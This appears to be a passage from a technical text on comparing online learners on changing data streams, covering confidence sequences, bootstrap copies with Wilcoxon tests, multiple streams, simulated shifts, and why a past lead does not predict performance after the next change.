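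With more than two learners, the evaluator can keep a set of those that may be the best. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) constructs sets that, with a chosen probability, contain at every step the learner with the best average so far. In one simulation, the best of three forecasters changes after steps 153 and 549, as one gets steadily worse and another improves. In the paper's study of wind-gust forecasts, some methods dropped out of the set and later returned, partly because the underlying weather model had changed. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (Li and Zhu, 2026) extends the idea to forecasters that issue ranges of outcomes and must keep their error rate below a limit. Neither method assumes a stationary stream.

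### One order and one set of shifts

These intervals account for randomness in the outcomes, given the forecasts and the stream. In the example with 100 blocks, once the first item of a block has been seen, the difference on the other 99 is known, so those 99 add no uncertainty about $\Delta_t$. The interval is valid, but only for the average over these 100 blocks. For judging whether A would also win on another 100 blocks, the relevant sample size is 100 blocks, not 10,000 items.

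The sample can be much smaller still. On the 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, the code that restarts is 977 bits shorter than the code that doesn't, and nearly all of that difference comes from one change point. This gives us only one observation of which code handles changes better in general, however long each segment is.

On stationary data, the evaluator can shuffle the items and run the comparison again. Shuffling a changing stream removes the changes, so the evaluator can use only the original order. A single run also doesn't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from chance effects, such as that of the random seed.

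Bifet and colleagues compared two random forests, which are collections of randomised decision trees, that used the same algorithm with different seeds. They ran ten copies of each forest and applied McNemar's test, which treats every example as a separate trial. Averaged over 13 real and artificial streams, the difference was significant in 42% to 80% of prequential comparisons, depending on how they divided the examples among the copies. The test may be right, because forests with different seeds do make slightly different predictions, and a tiny difference in accuracy becomes detectable on a long enough stream. But that difference comes from the seeds, not the algorithm. A confidence sequence has the same limitation, since it also compares two sequences of forecasts.

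### Copies, more streams and simulated shifts

Bifet and colleagues recommend running ten copies of each learner and comparing the copies' accuracies instead of the learners' results on single examples. In their bootstrap method, each copy gives each new example a random weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of the weights are 0, so a copy skips those examples in training, and it counts some others two or more times. The evaluator then applies Wilcoxon's signed-rank test to the ten pairs of accuracies, so the number of trials stays at ten however long the stream is.

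With bootstrap copies, this test found a difference between identical algorithms in 11% of comparisons. When 5% of one forest's predictions were replaced with random labels, the test found the difference in 80%. The 11% is about twice the intended false positive rate of 5%, probably because the copies aren't independent. They all go through the same stream and meet the same shifts in the same order, so their spread mostly reflects random seeds and which examples each copy trained on. Each copy also trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples, so it may adapt more slowly after a change than the learner it represents. The method takes ten times the computation, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

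Running both learners on several streams provides different shifts, and each stream counts as one trial. If two learners are equally good, the chance that the same one wins on all of five independent streams is 1 in 16, which doesn't reach the 5% level. Six wins out of six do, at 1 in 32. But independent streams are hard to find. For example, two collections of holiday photographs from the same years may share trends. Researchers also tend to choose streams that are public and easy to use, so the trials provide little evidence about other kinds of streams.

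Simulation gives as many replicates as the evaluator wants, with change points at different moments, though the conclusions can depend heavily on which shifts the designer chooses. In experiments by Bifet and colleagues, the test with bootstrap copies nearly always detected the degraded forest on real data about forest cover and electricity prices, but only 21% and 26% of the time on two versions of one artificial stream. An evaluator can also put simulated shifts into real data, for instance by swapping class labels at random moments. This keeps the inputs realistic, but real labels rarely change in that way.

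### A past lead and the next regime

Even a perfect estimate of $\Delta_t$ describes only the steps up to $t$. Choe and Ramdas distinguish the claim that one forecaster has done better from the claim that it will do better. Their method supports the first claim without assuming anything about how the data change, and for that reason it can't support the second. The result extends to future steps if the expected difference stays constant, but that assumption is especially doubtful on a changing stream.

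In one simulation, the first of two forecasters does better between steps 2,000 and 6,000, and the evidence for it grows large. The other forecaster then does better, and the evidence for the first shrinks again. A test that stopped at step 6,000 would have correctly rejected the hypothesis that the first forecaster was never ahead on average, but the evaluator could not have predicted the reversal from the first 6,000 scores.

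Past scores are more useful when the same kind of change has happened several times. If A has adapted faster than B after each of 20 changes in a stream, we can reasonably expect it to do so again after a similar change. A 900-bit lead from a long period without any change is not evidence of which learner adapts faster.
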